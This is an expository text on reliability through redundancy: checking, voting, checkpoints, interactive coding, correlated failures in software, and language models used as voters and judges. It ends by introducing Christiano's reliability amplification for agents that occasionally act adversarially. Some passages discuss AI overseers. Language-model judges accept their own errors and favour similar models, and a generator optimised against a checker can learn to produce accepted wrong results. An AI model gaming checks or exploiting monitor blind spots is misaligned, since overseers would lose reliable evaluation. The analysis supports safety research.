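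These figures count attempts but not checks. Let one check cost *c* times as much as one attempt. With a single checker, each attempt costs 1 + *c*, so the average total is (1 + *c*)/*A*. With two, the second needs to run only if the first accepts. The table compares them with voting on a step that has two possible answers, at ε = 10%:

| Method | Remaining error | Average cost | If *c* = 0.1 | If *c* = 1 |
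|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 2.3% | 1.14 + 1.14*c* | 1.26 | 2.29 |
| Two independent checks | 0.49% | 1.23 + 2.30*c* | 1.45 | 3.52 |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Majority of three, stopping when two agree | 2.8% | 2.18 | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| Vote until one answer leads by two | 1.2% | 2.44 | 2.44 | 2.44 |
| Vote until one answer leads by three | 0.14% | 3.74 | 3.74 | 3.74 |

One check and a majority vote of three copies leave similar error rates. Checking takes less work than running all three copies as long as *c* is below about 1.6. If voting stops as soon as two copies agree, checking takes less work only if a check takes less than about 0.9 of the work of an attempt.

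Running a step again is also a way to check it. When there are two possible answers, comparing the result with a second copy is equivalent to using a checker with *a* = *b* = ε. At ε = 10%, agreement multiplies the odds that the result is correct by 9, so a second copy is better evidence than the checker in the example. Discarding both copies when they disagree and starting again is the same as voting until one answer leads by two. A separate checker is worth having when it takes much less work than the step or is much more accurate.

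Aksu compares checking with majority voting for a solver that is right 55% of the time, a checker that misjudges 20% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and a target error of 0.1%. Five independent checks are enough, for a total of a few dozen calls, compared with about 1,400 for a majority vote. The 1,400 figure comes from Hoeffding's bound, which is loose. An exact calculation gives about 950 votes, and voting until one answer leads by 35 takes about 350 on average. Checking still takes about a tenth as many calls as that, but only because the example assumes that judging an answer is much easier than producing one and that five independent checkers exist.

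### Checks that repeat the same mistake

The odds multiply at every check only if each check brings new evidence. Suppose the 20% of wrong results that pass the checker all contain a flaw it cannot detect. A second run of the same checker accepts them all again. If its false rejections are random, it also rejects another 5% of the right results, so the remaining error rises from 2.3% to 2.4%.

In a milder case, a tenth of the wrong results always pass, and each of the others passes a given check with probability one ninth. A single check still accepts 20% of wrong results. Two checks leave an error rate of 1.35%, compared with 0.49% if the checks were independent. Three checks leave 1.29%, and four leave 1.35%. After the third check, nearly all the remaining wrong results are ones that always pass, so further checks mostly remove right results.

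Aksu proves that no series of checks on the same evidence can be more reliable than the best single decision based on that evidence. Common-cause failures, which affect several copies at once, limit voting for a similar reason.

Language models that check their own answers can have very high false-acceptance rates. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three models 500 school mathematics problems and then asked each model whether its own wrong solutions were correct. GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised 137 of its 168 errors, DeepSeek-Chat 17 of 30, and Claude 3 Haiku 15 of 148. Their false-acceptance rates were about 18%, 43% and 90%. Li didn't measure how often the models rejected right answers, so a model that called every solution wrong would have had a false-acceptance rate of zero. For the same reason, these rates are not enough to calculate the error after acceptance.

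Li also let the models verify and solve again for up to three rounds. This corrected 68% of GPT-3.5's errors and 61% of Haiku's. DeepSeek-Chat had the highest initial accuracy, but its correction rate stayed at 20% after the first round. Li suggests that its errors were deeper, more often misreadings of the problem than arithmetic slips. The evidence for this is weak because there were only 30 errors and the models classified them themselves. All three models are also much less capable than those of 2026.

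### Resampling until the tests pass

Programmers often check code with unit tests, which run it on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with known answers. If a language model's program fails, they can sample new programs until one passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies how well this method can work when the tests are incomplete.

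The experiments used two collections of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The original unit tests served as the checker, and a much larger set of hidden tests determined whether an accepted program was correct. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A wrong program also rounded the numbers down to integers, but passed because the original tests contained only integers.

Taking more samples doesn't reduce the false-acceptance rate of such tests, so accuracy has a ceiling however many samples are taken. Stroebl and colleagues also found that programs that passed the tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For many of these models, the share of wrong programs was so large that unlimited resampling could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the experiment.

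Extra attempts can even do harm, because tasks differ in difficulty. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, Stroebl and colleagues modelled 58% of the tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program per attempt, and 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accepted every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. These values give the following results, as shares of all tasks:

| Attempt | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | Wrong share of acceptances |
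|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 16% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 42% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 58% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 62% |
| Total, no limit on attempts | 71.6% | 28.4% | 28% |

The easy tasks soon drop out, and the remaining tasks are mostly hard ones, on which 63% of accepted programs are wrong. From the third attempt on, a program that passes is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, stopping after two attempts is best. If a wrong program does ten times as much harm, making no attempts is best. The formula for a constant ε leaves out this effect because it gives the same error after acceptance on every attempt.

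In the direct measurements, where a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four Llama and Code Llama models shown, even with no penalty for computation. The wrong share rose much more slowly for some models than for others, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why. Their percentages apply to the models and tests of 2024, but any checker that sometimes accepts wrong programs imposes a ceiling of this kind.

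Aksu (2026) adds the case of a generator optimised to pass the checker. It may learn to produce the wrong results that the checker accepts, so the relevant *a* is the highest rate at which any generator could get wrong results accepted. This rate is zero for a sound proof checker, a program that verifies every inference in a formal proof. A human judge of a long proof offers no comparable guarantee. For a learned scoring model, the rate may be close to one, even if the model rarely accepts ordinary mistakes.

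### How often to check

Checking after every step can be wasteful if a check takes as much work as several steps. Checking less often means redoing more work after each failure. Engineers face this tradeoff when they decide how often a long computer job should save its state to a checkpoint, which it returns to after a crash.

Suppose that saving takes *C* minutes, that crashes come at random once every *M* minutes on average, and that the job works for *T* minutes between checkpoints. Saving then adds *C*/*T* minutes to each minute of work. A crash destroys about *T*/2 minutes of work on average, and there are 1/*M* crashes per minute, so crashes add about *T*/(2*M*). The total overhead is

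*C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*).

Its derivative is −*C*/*T*² + 1/(2*M*), which is zero at

*T* = √(2*CM*).

This is Young's checkpoint interval. With *C* = 1 minute and *M* = 200 minutes, it is 20 minutes. Saving and lost work then each add 5%, for a total of 10%. An interval of 10 or 40 minutes gives a total of 12.5%, so the exact choice isn't critical. The derivation assumes that *C* is much smaller than *M* and ignores repeated crashes within an interval. If restarting takes no time, an exact calculation gives a best interval of 19.3 minutes and an overhead of 10.7%.

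Without checkpoints, a 1,000-minute job must start again after each crash and takes 200 × (e^5 − 1) minutes on average, or about 20 days. Checkpoints every 20 minutes reduce the average to about 18½ hours.

Unlike a crash, a silent error is found only at the next check. The whole interval is then lost instead of half of it, so the overhead becomes *C*/*T* + *T*/*M* and the best interval shrinks to √(*CM*), or 14 minutes in the example. The same rule applies to steps. At ε = 1%, errors come once every 100 steps on average, so a check that takes as much work as one step should follow about every ten steps. If the check never errs, a computation of 1,000 steps then takes about 1,216 steps' worth of work, compared with 3,060 for voting until one answer leads by three.

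That comparison depends on a very good checker. A block of ten steps at ε = 1% contains an error 9.6% of the time. If the checker accepts 20% of wrong blocks (*a*) and rejects 5% of correct ones (*b*), 2.2% of accepted blocks are wrong, and all 100 blocks are right 11% of the time. To raise that to 95%, *a* has to be below about 0.5%.

### A search that can retrace its steps

If a check misses an error, the next checkpoint contains that error, so returning to the checkpoint doesn't help. The noisy binary search of Feige and colleagues avoids this problem because it can undo any earlier decision.

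Binary search finds an item's place in a sorted list by repeatedly comparing it with the middle entry and keeping the half where it belongs. These halves form a tree, with the whole list at the root and single places at the leaves. One wrong comparison sends an ordinary search into a branch that doesn't contain the right place. A version that tolerates errors first compares the item with both ends of the current interval. If either comparison puts the item outside, the search moves back to the previous, larger interval. Otherwise it compares the item with the middle and moves down. At a leaf, the search repeats its checks. Each check that agrees raises a confidence count, and each one that disagrees lowers the count or sends the search back up.

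If each comparison is wrong 10% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%. Each move therefore goes in the right direction at least that often, and the average progress is at least 0.458 levels per move. A move in the wrong direction takes another move to undo, so the search succeeds if the right moves outnumber the wrong ones by at least the depth of the tree. *Compressed Communication Complexity of Longest Common Prefixes* (2018) uses this way of counting for a search in a sequence of unknown length, where the number of comparisons depends on the logarithm of the item's position.

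For a list of a million entries, the tree has a depth of 20, and the walk needs about 85 moves, or 255 comparisons, to reduce the chance of failure to 1%. An ordinary binary search that repeats each comparison until one answer leads by four needs only about 100 comparisons. But the required lead increases with the depth of the tree, so repetition needs more and more comparisons per level, while the walk approaches a constant 6.6. Beyond about 600 levels, the walk needs fewer comparisons. No list is that long, but a computation can easily involve that many successive decisions. The walk works for such a computation if a quick test can show at any point whether an earlier decision was wrong, as the comparisons with the ends of the interval do here.

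The walk is also far from the theoretical optimum. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) gives a lower bound that adds the comparisons needed to locate the place to those needed to confirm it. Locating it takes about log₂ *n*/(1 − *h*(ε)) comparisons, where 1 − *h*(ε) is the most information one noisy answer can provide. For a million entries with ε = 10% and δ = 1%, the leading terms give about 37 comparisons to locate the place and five to confirm it.

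Retracing works only if repeating a comparison can give a different answer. *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (2025) considers comparisons that give the same wrong answer every time. Its search therefore compares the item with several neighbouring entries and takes the majority result. Each move then improves the position with probability at least 9/10, but the search may end near the right position instead of exactly at it.

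### Rewinding a conversation

Two people working out an answer together over a noisy line face the same problem, made harder because neither sees what the other received. *Coding for Interactive Communication* (Gelles, 2015) gives the example of a chess game by telephone. One player says "B2 to B4", the other hears "D2 to D4", and from then on their boards don't match.

An ordinary error-correcting code protects a long message efficiently by encoding it as a whole. In a conversation, each message depends on the replies so far, so a speaker doesn't know in advance everything they will send. Each bit can be encoded separately, but to keep the error probability of an *n*-bit conversation below δ, each bit needs an error probability of about δ/*n*. *Interactive Communication with Unknown Noise Rate* (2015) points out that the total length then grows faster than *n*.

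Leonard Schulman showed in the 1990s that a constant factor is enough. *Multiparty Interactive Coding over Networks of Intersecting Broadcast Links* (2021) traces two methods, rewinding after an error and tree codes, to his early papers.

In the rewinding method, the two parties carry on the original conversation for a while and then compare fingerprints of everything said so far. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string computed from a longer one in a way that rarely gives different texts the same fingerprint. The parties continue if the fingerprints match, and otherwise delete the most recent part of the conversation and repeat it. Each comparison covers the whole record and uses a new random choice of fingerprint, so if one comparison misses a difference, the next can still find it.

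Gelles analyses a simple version in which both parties send a message in every round, containing the next symbol of the conversation, the length of the sender's record and a fingerprint of it. If lengths and fingerprints match, both add a symbol to their records. If not, a party deletes its last symbol unless its record is the shorter one. Let *m* be the length of the correct opening that both records share. The progress of the conversation is measured by

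3*m* − (length of one record) − (length of the other).

A round without noise raises this score by at least 1, because either both records grow by a correct symbol, which adds 3 − 2, or at least one party deletes a wrong symbol. A corrupted round lowers the score by at most 3. If noise corrupts one message in 16, at most one round in eight is corrupted, so after *n* rounds the score is at least 7*n*/8 − 3*n*/8 = *n*/2. A conversation of *n*₀ symbols is complete after 2*n*₀ rounds unless too many fingerprints match by accident, which is unlikely. The argument works as long as noise corrupts less than one eighth of the messages, even if an adversary chooses which ones.

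This version needs messages long enough to state the length of the record. If each message is a single bit, the parties have to agree on how far to rewind without sending that length. In a scheme by Bernhard Haeupler, which Gelles describes, they compare fingerprints at a few earlier meeting points. If none match, they try points about twice as far back, but only after the attempt has lasted about as many rounds as they might have to undo, so a few errors can't cause a long rewind.

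When noise is rare, the overhead follows the rule for silent errors. If the parties exchange *c* bits of checks after every *k* bits of conversation, the best *k* is about √(*c*/ε), which gives an overhead of about 2√(*c*ε). With 16 bits of checks and ε = 0.01%, they should check every 400 bits, and the overhead is about 8%. Haeupler's scheme achieves an overhead of order √ε for random noise. An earlier scheme by Gillat Kol and Ran Raz, in which the parties go back to fixed points in the conversation, has an overhead of order √(ε log(1/ε)).

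*Coding for interactive communication* (Schulman, 1996) uses tree codes, which don't require explicit rewinding, to simulate any two-way conversation with a constant slowdown. In a tree code, each symbol depends on everything its sender has sent before. If two possible histories diverge, their encodings differ in at least a fixed fraction of the symbols sent since then. An old message therefore becomes easier to decode as the conversation continues, and a party that discovers an earlier misunderstanding can resume from where it occurred. Schulman's scheme tolerates an adversary who corrupts up to one symbol in 240. Later tree-code schemes come close to one in four, the limit for conversations in which the noise can't affect whose turn it is. Gelles notes that tree codes still had no efficient construction, so the practical schemes rely on other methods.

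A constant overhead can still be large. *A Lower Bound on the Essential Interactive Capacity* (2019) proves that, for a broad class of binary channels, conversations can achieve at least 0.0302 times the best rate for one-way messages. The overhead is therefore at most about 33 times that of one-way transmission, however noisy the channel, provided that some information gets through. The overhead can grow when there are more than two parties. On a network where each party has at most *d* links, Schulman and Sridhar Rajagopalan's method multiplies the number of rounds by a factor of order log *d*.

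## Independence of failures and the effect of shared errors

The formulas for voting multiply the failure probabilities of separate copies, which is valid only if the copies fail independently. Copies of a step often fail together because they work on the same input and usually share a design. A vote among such copies can be hardly more reliable than a single copy, or even less reliable.

### What independence requires

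Copies fail independently if, for every group of them, the probability that the whole group fails equals the product of its members' failure probabilities. Without this condition, the individual error rates don't determine how often a vote is wrong. Suppose three copies are each wrong 10% of the time. Their majority is wrong 2.8% of the time if they fail independently, 10% if all three always fail together, 15% if exactly two fail whenever any do, and 0% if no two ever fail together.

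Von Neumann explicitly stated that his restoration formula requires independence. Without it, he could guarantee only that the error of a vote is at most ε + 3η, the bound for computing gates, which allows the error to grow at every operation.

Testing copies in pairs cannot show that they all fail independently. Suppose that all of 101 copies fail in one run out of 910, and that exactly ten, chosen at random, fail in every other run. Each copy then fails 10% of the time, and each pair fails together 1% of the time, as it would if failures were independent. But the majority is wrong once in 910 runs, while a majority of 101 independent copies would be wrong less than once in 10^22 runs.

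### Inputs that are hard for every copy

Copies can fail independently on any given input and still fail together more often than their average error rates imply if some inputs are harder than others. If each copy is wrong 60% of the time on a two-way question, a majority vote of three copies is wrong 65% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time.

Suppose that each copy is wrong 60% of the time on 10% of questions, and 1% of the time on the rest. The average error rate is 6.9%. Someone who knew only this average and assumed independence would expect a majority vote of three copies to reduce the error to 1.4%, and a vote of 101 copies to practically eliminate it. In fact, three votes reduce it only to 6.5%, and 101 votes raise it to 9.8%. As the number of votes grows, the error approaches 10%, the share of questions on which each copy is wrong more often than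 right.

Von Neumann considered it unrealistic to assume that a component's probability of failure, ε, is constant. He thought a realistic analysis would have to find the conditions under which each component works well enough, determine where these conditions overlap, and then redo the statistics, but he did not attempt one.

### Causes that copies share

A misleading instruction or a corrupted input can make every copy give the same wrong answer, even if the step is otherwise easy. This is a common-cause failure. If it happens with probability *c* at each step, no number of votes can reduce the error per step below *c*. A run of *s* steps that all have to be right then succeeds with probability at most

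(1 − *c*)^*s*.

At *c* = 0.1%, a run of 1,000 steps succeeds at most about 37% of the time. The table compares this case with full independence. In both cases, each copy is wrong 1% of the time in total.

| Votes per step | Success over 1,000 steps, independent failures | Success if 0.1% of steps defeat all copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 3 | 74% | 29% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 36.5% |
| 7 | 99.97% | 36.8% |

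Shared errors make up only a tenth of each copy's errors, but they account for almost all the failures that remain after five votes. For a 95% chance of success, the shared error rate would have to be below about 0.005% per step, the same limit that a single copy would have to meet without voting.

### Errors that lead to more errors

One error can also make the next more likely. Suppose three people judge a question with two possible answers, and each would be wrong 10% of the time alone. The second and third see the first person's answer, and each has a 50% chance of repeating it. Each person is still wrong 10% of the time, but the majority is now wrong 8.2% of the time, compared with 2.8% if they all answered independently. A similar effect can occur when a language model continues a text that contains its own earlier mistakes.

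Von Neumann warned that a machine with feedback may be one that "remembers its mistakes, so to speak, and thereafter perpetuates them." His example is a component that feeds its output back into its input and fires at every other time step. It stores one bit, which is whether it fires at even or odd steps. A mistake switches it from one to the other, and it stays switched until the next mistake.

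If each wire feeds back only into its own component, a bundle of such components is no more durable than a single one. This is one reason multiplexing shuffles the wires.

### Programs written independently

Hardware parts that wear out separately fail almost independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the same doesn't immediately follow for software, whose failures come from design faults. Identical copies of a program contain the same faults. N-version programming, which Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) traces to 1978, is meant to avoid this. Several teams write a program from the same specification, the versions run in parallel, and a voter takes the majority output.

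Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether versions of a program written separately from one specification fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions, and Knight and Leveson ran each on a million test cases.

Under independence, the versions' individual failure rates determine how often failures should coincide. If version *i* fails on a test with probability *p*_*i*, then no version fails with probability *P*₀, the product of all the (1 − *p*_*i*), and exactly one fails with probability

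*P*₁ = *P*₀ Σ *p*_*i*/(1 − *p*_*i*).

The probability that more than one version fails on a test is 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁, where *P*₀ is the probability that none fails and *P*₁ is the probability that exactly one fails. For example, if each of 27 versions failed independently on one test in 1,000, more than one would fail on about 345 tests in a million.

Each program was extremely reliable on its own, but Knight and Leveson found substantially more coinciding failures than independence would predict, and they rejected the independence model at the 99% confidence level. Ganssle, who edits a newsletter for engineers, stresses that many versions failed in exactly the same way on the same input. Such failures harm a vote more than differing wrong answers would, because the failed versions agree with each other.

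Proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that some critics had made inaccurate statements about their work. They had limited their conclusion to the one problem that the programmers had solved, and had called for careful use of the method and for reliability calculations that include dependent errors. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson published a follow-up, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, in 1990.

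A single experiment can't show that versions of other programs would also fail together. But a claim of independence also needs evidence, and Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't provide it at very high reliability. Showing with 95% confidence that two versions fail together less than once in a billion uses would take about three billion uses without a joint failure. Even confirming the shared error limit of 0.005% per step in the earlier example would take about 60,000 test steps without a shared error.

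### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained coinciding failures with a model in which the teams work entirely independently. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input *x*. This is the difficulty of the input. Two programs written separately both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over the inputs that occur in use, this gives

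P(both fail) = *p*² + Var(θ),

where *p* is the average failure probability and Var(θ) is the variance of the difficulty. The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. Otherwise, two programs fail together more often than *p*², even if their authors never influenced each other.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods. An input that is difficult with one method may be easy with another, so each method has its own difficulty function. The probability that both programs fail becomes

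*p*_A *p*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

as Littlewood and Rushby (2010) state in a draft of a later paper. The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to have trouble with the same inputs. If inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, it is negative, and the pair is more reliable than two independent programs would be.

Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that a new program fails on each of these with probability 10% but never on the others. One program then fails once in 1,000 uses. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together once in a million uses, but here they do so once in 10,000. That is 100 times the rate under independence, but still only a tenth of the rate for a single program. If the second program uses a different method, which has only half of its hard inputs in common with the first, the rate of joint failure falls to once in 20,000, and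 it falls to zero if the methods have none in common.

### How much diversity can still help

Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, think that many people drew too negative a conclusion from these results. Without independence, an engineer can't multiply two programs' failure rates to find how often both will fail, but the second program may still improve reliability considerably. They note that Knight and Leveson's experiments found large benefits on average. They also cite Airbus flight control systems, which despite very extensive use had apparently had no critical failure in any part protected by diverse software. An A330 had an accident in 2008 because of a poor algorithm for filtering sensor data, but that software had no diverse backup.

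This evidence supports using diversity, but the average benefit in an experiment doesn't determine how often the particular pair of programs in a new system will fail together. Littlewood and Rushby therefore studied an arrangement in which a reliability claim is easier to justify.

Their example is the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code and had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and either one can shut down the reactor. The secondary system may be simple enough to have no design faults at all. Let *p*_A be the probability that the primary system fails on a demand, and *p*_B the probability that the secondary system is not perfect. Ignoring hardware breakdowns, both can fail only if the primary fails on that demand and the secondary is imperfect.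 Whether the secondary is perfect doesn't depend on the demand, so once the two probabilities are known,

P(both fail) ≤ *p*_A *p*_B.

With *p*_A = 0.1% and *p*_B = 1%, the bound is one failure in 100,000 demands. It holds even if an imperfect secondary system fails every time the primary does.

Uncertainty about the two failure probabilities can reintroduce dependence. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that both are a tenth of their estimated values or 1.9 times those values. The average of each probability stays the same, but the average of their product rises to 1.8 in 100,000. Letting either system trigger a shutdown can also cause more unnecessary shutdowns.

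### Shared errors among language models

Using models from different companies resembles hiring separate programming teams. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. It uses 349 models and 12,032 questions from one public leaderboard, and 71 models and 14,042 questions from another.

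On the first leaderboard, pairs of models gave the same answer on 42% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, where each question had three wrong answers, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

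This measure doesn't show how often two models are both wrong, and some agreement is natural because some wrong answers are more tempting. But errors that concentrate on one wrong answer harm a plurality vote whatever the cause. The agreement rate would be about 60% if one of the three wrong answers attracted 75% of the errors. Suppose that on a hard question each model is wrong 60% of the time. That wrong answer then gets 45% of the votes and the right one 40%, so a vote among many models usually fails. If the errors were spread evenly, each wrong answer would get only 20%, and the right one would usually win.

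Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after they accounted for shared companies and architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with another measure, which corrects for the fact that two accurate models agree often simply because both are right. It is

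κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair being measured would agree if their errors were spread evenly over the wrong options. On questions with four options, two models that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 65% of questions by chance. If they agree on 75%, κ is 0.28. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option.

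Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. On two sets of difficult questions, κ rose with accuracy. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar errors, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The researchers did not establish its cause. Both studies appeared in 2025 and relied mainly on multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how similar newer models' errors are in open-ended work.

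Shared errors also weaken checking. A model that judges another's answer by comparing it with its own accepts a wrong answer whenever both make the same mistake. In an experiment with nine judges and 39 other models, Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from a smaller model in its own family as correct, compared with 67% of answers from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

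### A vote among three agents

In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) examined voting among different models that read saved web pages of the European Chemicals Agency and listed the hazard statements for each substance. Three models each processed nine substances ten times, and the vote kept every statement that a majority reported. An answer was correct only if the whole list matched the agency's record.

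From the results, the researchers estimated the probability of failure for a mix of substances in which 80% have two or more hazard statements:

| System | Failed runs | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | – | 3.6% to 6.2% |
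| Vote, estimated from the voted results | 1 of 90 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

The ranges reflect different prior assumptions and leave out sampling error. Voting was clearly better than the two weaker models but not clearly better than GPT-5-mini alone. It corrected 36 of the 37 single-model failures. The other occurred when a call to Gemini was lost and the remaining two models had to agree.

In the calculated version, the system fails if the voter fails or at least two models do. With θ_V for the voter's failure probability and Φ for the probability that at least two models fail,

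θ_system = θ_V + (1 − θ_V)Φ.

The table assumes θ_V = 0.1%. If the voter failed 5% of the time, the estimate for the vote would rise to between 8.3% and 10.8%, about the same as for Gemini alone.

Tunctürk and colleagues also varied the fraction of the best model's failures that all three models share. Raising this fraction from zero to one increased the upper estimate only from 6.2% to 7.2%. The effect is small because the rate of shared failures can't exceed the best model's failure rate, which was very low. The formula omits errors that only the two weaker models share, although these are enough to outvote the best model.

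The experiment can't show how often that happens. If failures were independent, we would expect both weaker models to fail in the same run about three times on substances with several hazard statements. This never happened, but all of Gemini's failures came from one substance and all of Qwen's from three others. There were seven such substances, so the probability that Gemini's would fall outside Qwen's three by chance was 4/7. Qwen failed on its three substances in every run, so if Gemini's difficult substance had been among them, the vote would have failed about seven more times. The 270 calls therefore provide much less evidence about shared errors than their number suggests.

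### What reduces shared errors

Because adding copies cannot remove shared errors, a less reliable copy can be more useful than a more reliable one that fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose a safeguard fails 10% of the time. Adding a second that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first also fails, reduces the joint failure rate to 5%. Adding one that fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, reduces it to 2%. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this reasoning to techniques for making AI systems safe. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but in 10% of cases if their failures always coincide. Dung and Mai compare seven techniques on theoretical grounds and tentatively conclude that many of the conditions that would defeat one would also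 defeat others.

Running the same model again removes only errors that vary from run to run. Changing the prompt or making the model's choice of words more random may add little variety. Kim and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues (2024), who found that such changes did not fix the lack of variety in a single model's outputs. That study measured variety in general, so a different prompt might still correct a particular misreading.

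Using different models reduces shared errors only somewhat. On the first leaderboard in Kim and colleagues' study, a shared company was associated with 7 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers, and a shared base architecture with 8 points more. Models that share neither still agree on wrong answers far more often than the 13% expected if errors were random.

The models that differ most from the others may also be less accurate. Kim and colleagues simulated a labour market in which firms used language models to rank applicants, and compared the results with human ratings. Firms hired the best applicants when they used the latest models, even though these made more similar errors than models chosen at random. Replacing a strong model in a vote with a weaker but more unusual one is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces shared errors enough to outweigh the loss of accuracy.

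Littlewood and Miller's formula shows that programs developed by different methods can in theory fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, but only if each method is strong where the other is weak. Asking separate teams to work alone doesn't ensure this. An engineer can instead require different algorithms, or pair a complex program with a much simpler one, as at Sizewell B. According to Shape of Code, language models have greatly reduced the cost of writing a program, and people have started to experiment with producing many versions from one specification. The versions may still share errors if one model writes them all.

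Using separate sources of information can prevent errors that no change of model or method would prevent. Nuclear protection systems often have separate channels that measure temperature, pressure and flow, so a misleading reading of one quantity need not affect the others. By contrast, Knight and Leveson's programmers all used one specification, and the three agents in the hazard study all read the same saved page. If the specification had been wrong or the page had belonged to another substance, every programmer or agent could have worked correctly and still produced the wrong result. These studies did not vary the information, so they don't measure how much separate sources would have helped.

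Copies also have to work separately. In the three-judge example, hiding the first answer from the other two reduces the majority's error from 8.2% to 2.8% without improving anyone's judgement. Hiding the answer doesn't help when all three find a question difficult or have read the same false statement.

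## From gates to agents: Christiano's reliability amplification

Majority voting works best when the copies don't see one another's answers. But in October 2016, Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend), proposed a scheme in which the copies talk before they vote. He wanted to use redundancy to make long deliberations reliable, as it does for long computations. Good deliberators often reach different answers, though, and voting doesn't help unless they can agree on one.

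He called the problem reliability amplification: given an agent that usually acts well, build from it a procedure that does so more reliably.

### Agents that are almost always benign

A policy is a rule that determines the next action from everything observed so far. Roughly, a benign policy never works against the people it serves, whatever input it receives. Christiano treats an agent as a probability distribution over policies, so using the agent means drawing a policy at random from that distribution. The agent is ε-close to benign if its distribution is within total variation distance ε of some distribution over benign policies. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event.

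Each draw in effect produces a benign policy with probability 1 − ε and an adversary with probability ε, so ε acts as the agent's error rate per step. A bad draw can do more harm than a failed gate because the gate only flips its output, while an adversary may choose the most damaging action available.

Reliability amplification starts with an agent that is ε-close to benign. The goal is a procedure that is δ-close to a benign agent of similar capability, with δ much smaller than ε. The procedure may use any number of copies of the original agent within a time limit, such as a day. Christiano acknowledged that the problem is impossible in this general form, so any solution has to assume more about the agents.

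### Why capability amplification multiplies failures

The need for reliability comes from a companion proposal, *Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2016), in which a person or program combines many calls to a weak agent into a slower but stronger one. Christiano's example is a question-answering system that can't say whether table salt or sugar is more soluble in water, but can say that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar. A person who asks for both figures can conclude that sugar is about six times as soluble. If the system had given 36 grams for salt, the ratio would have been wrong by a factor of ten.

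Suppose a combined answer depends on ten decisions and one bad decision spoils it. At ε = 1%, the answer is bad 9.6% of the time. Each further round of amplification multiplies the failure rate by about ten, until it approaches 1. An agent that fails once in a billion uses would fail 63% of the time after nine rounds.

Christiano's illustrative limits allow many more calls than ten. An agent that takes one second per run can run 86,400 times in a day, even without parallel copies. If each run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the agent has a 58% chance of failing at least once that day.

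### Three agents and an approval vote

Christiano's scheme draws three agents independently. They talk for a while, and each proposes an action. Each agent then approves any number of the three proposals, and the scheme picks at random among those with the most approvals.

| Bad agents | Probability | At ε = 1% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1 − ε)³ | 97.03% | A benign action |
| 1 | 3ε(1 − ε)² | 2.94% | Depends on the vote |
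| 2 | 3ε²(1 − ε) | 0.030% | Presumably a bad action |
| 3 | ε³ | 0.0001% | A bad action |

Let *q* be the probability that the bad proposal wins when exactly one agent is bad. If two bad agents always get their way, the scheme's error is

δ = 3ε(1 − ε)²*q* + 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ ≈ 3ε*q* + 3ε².

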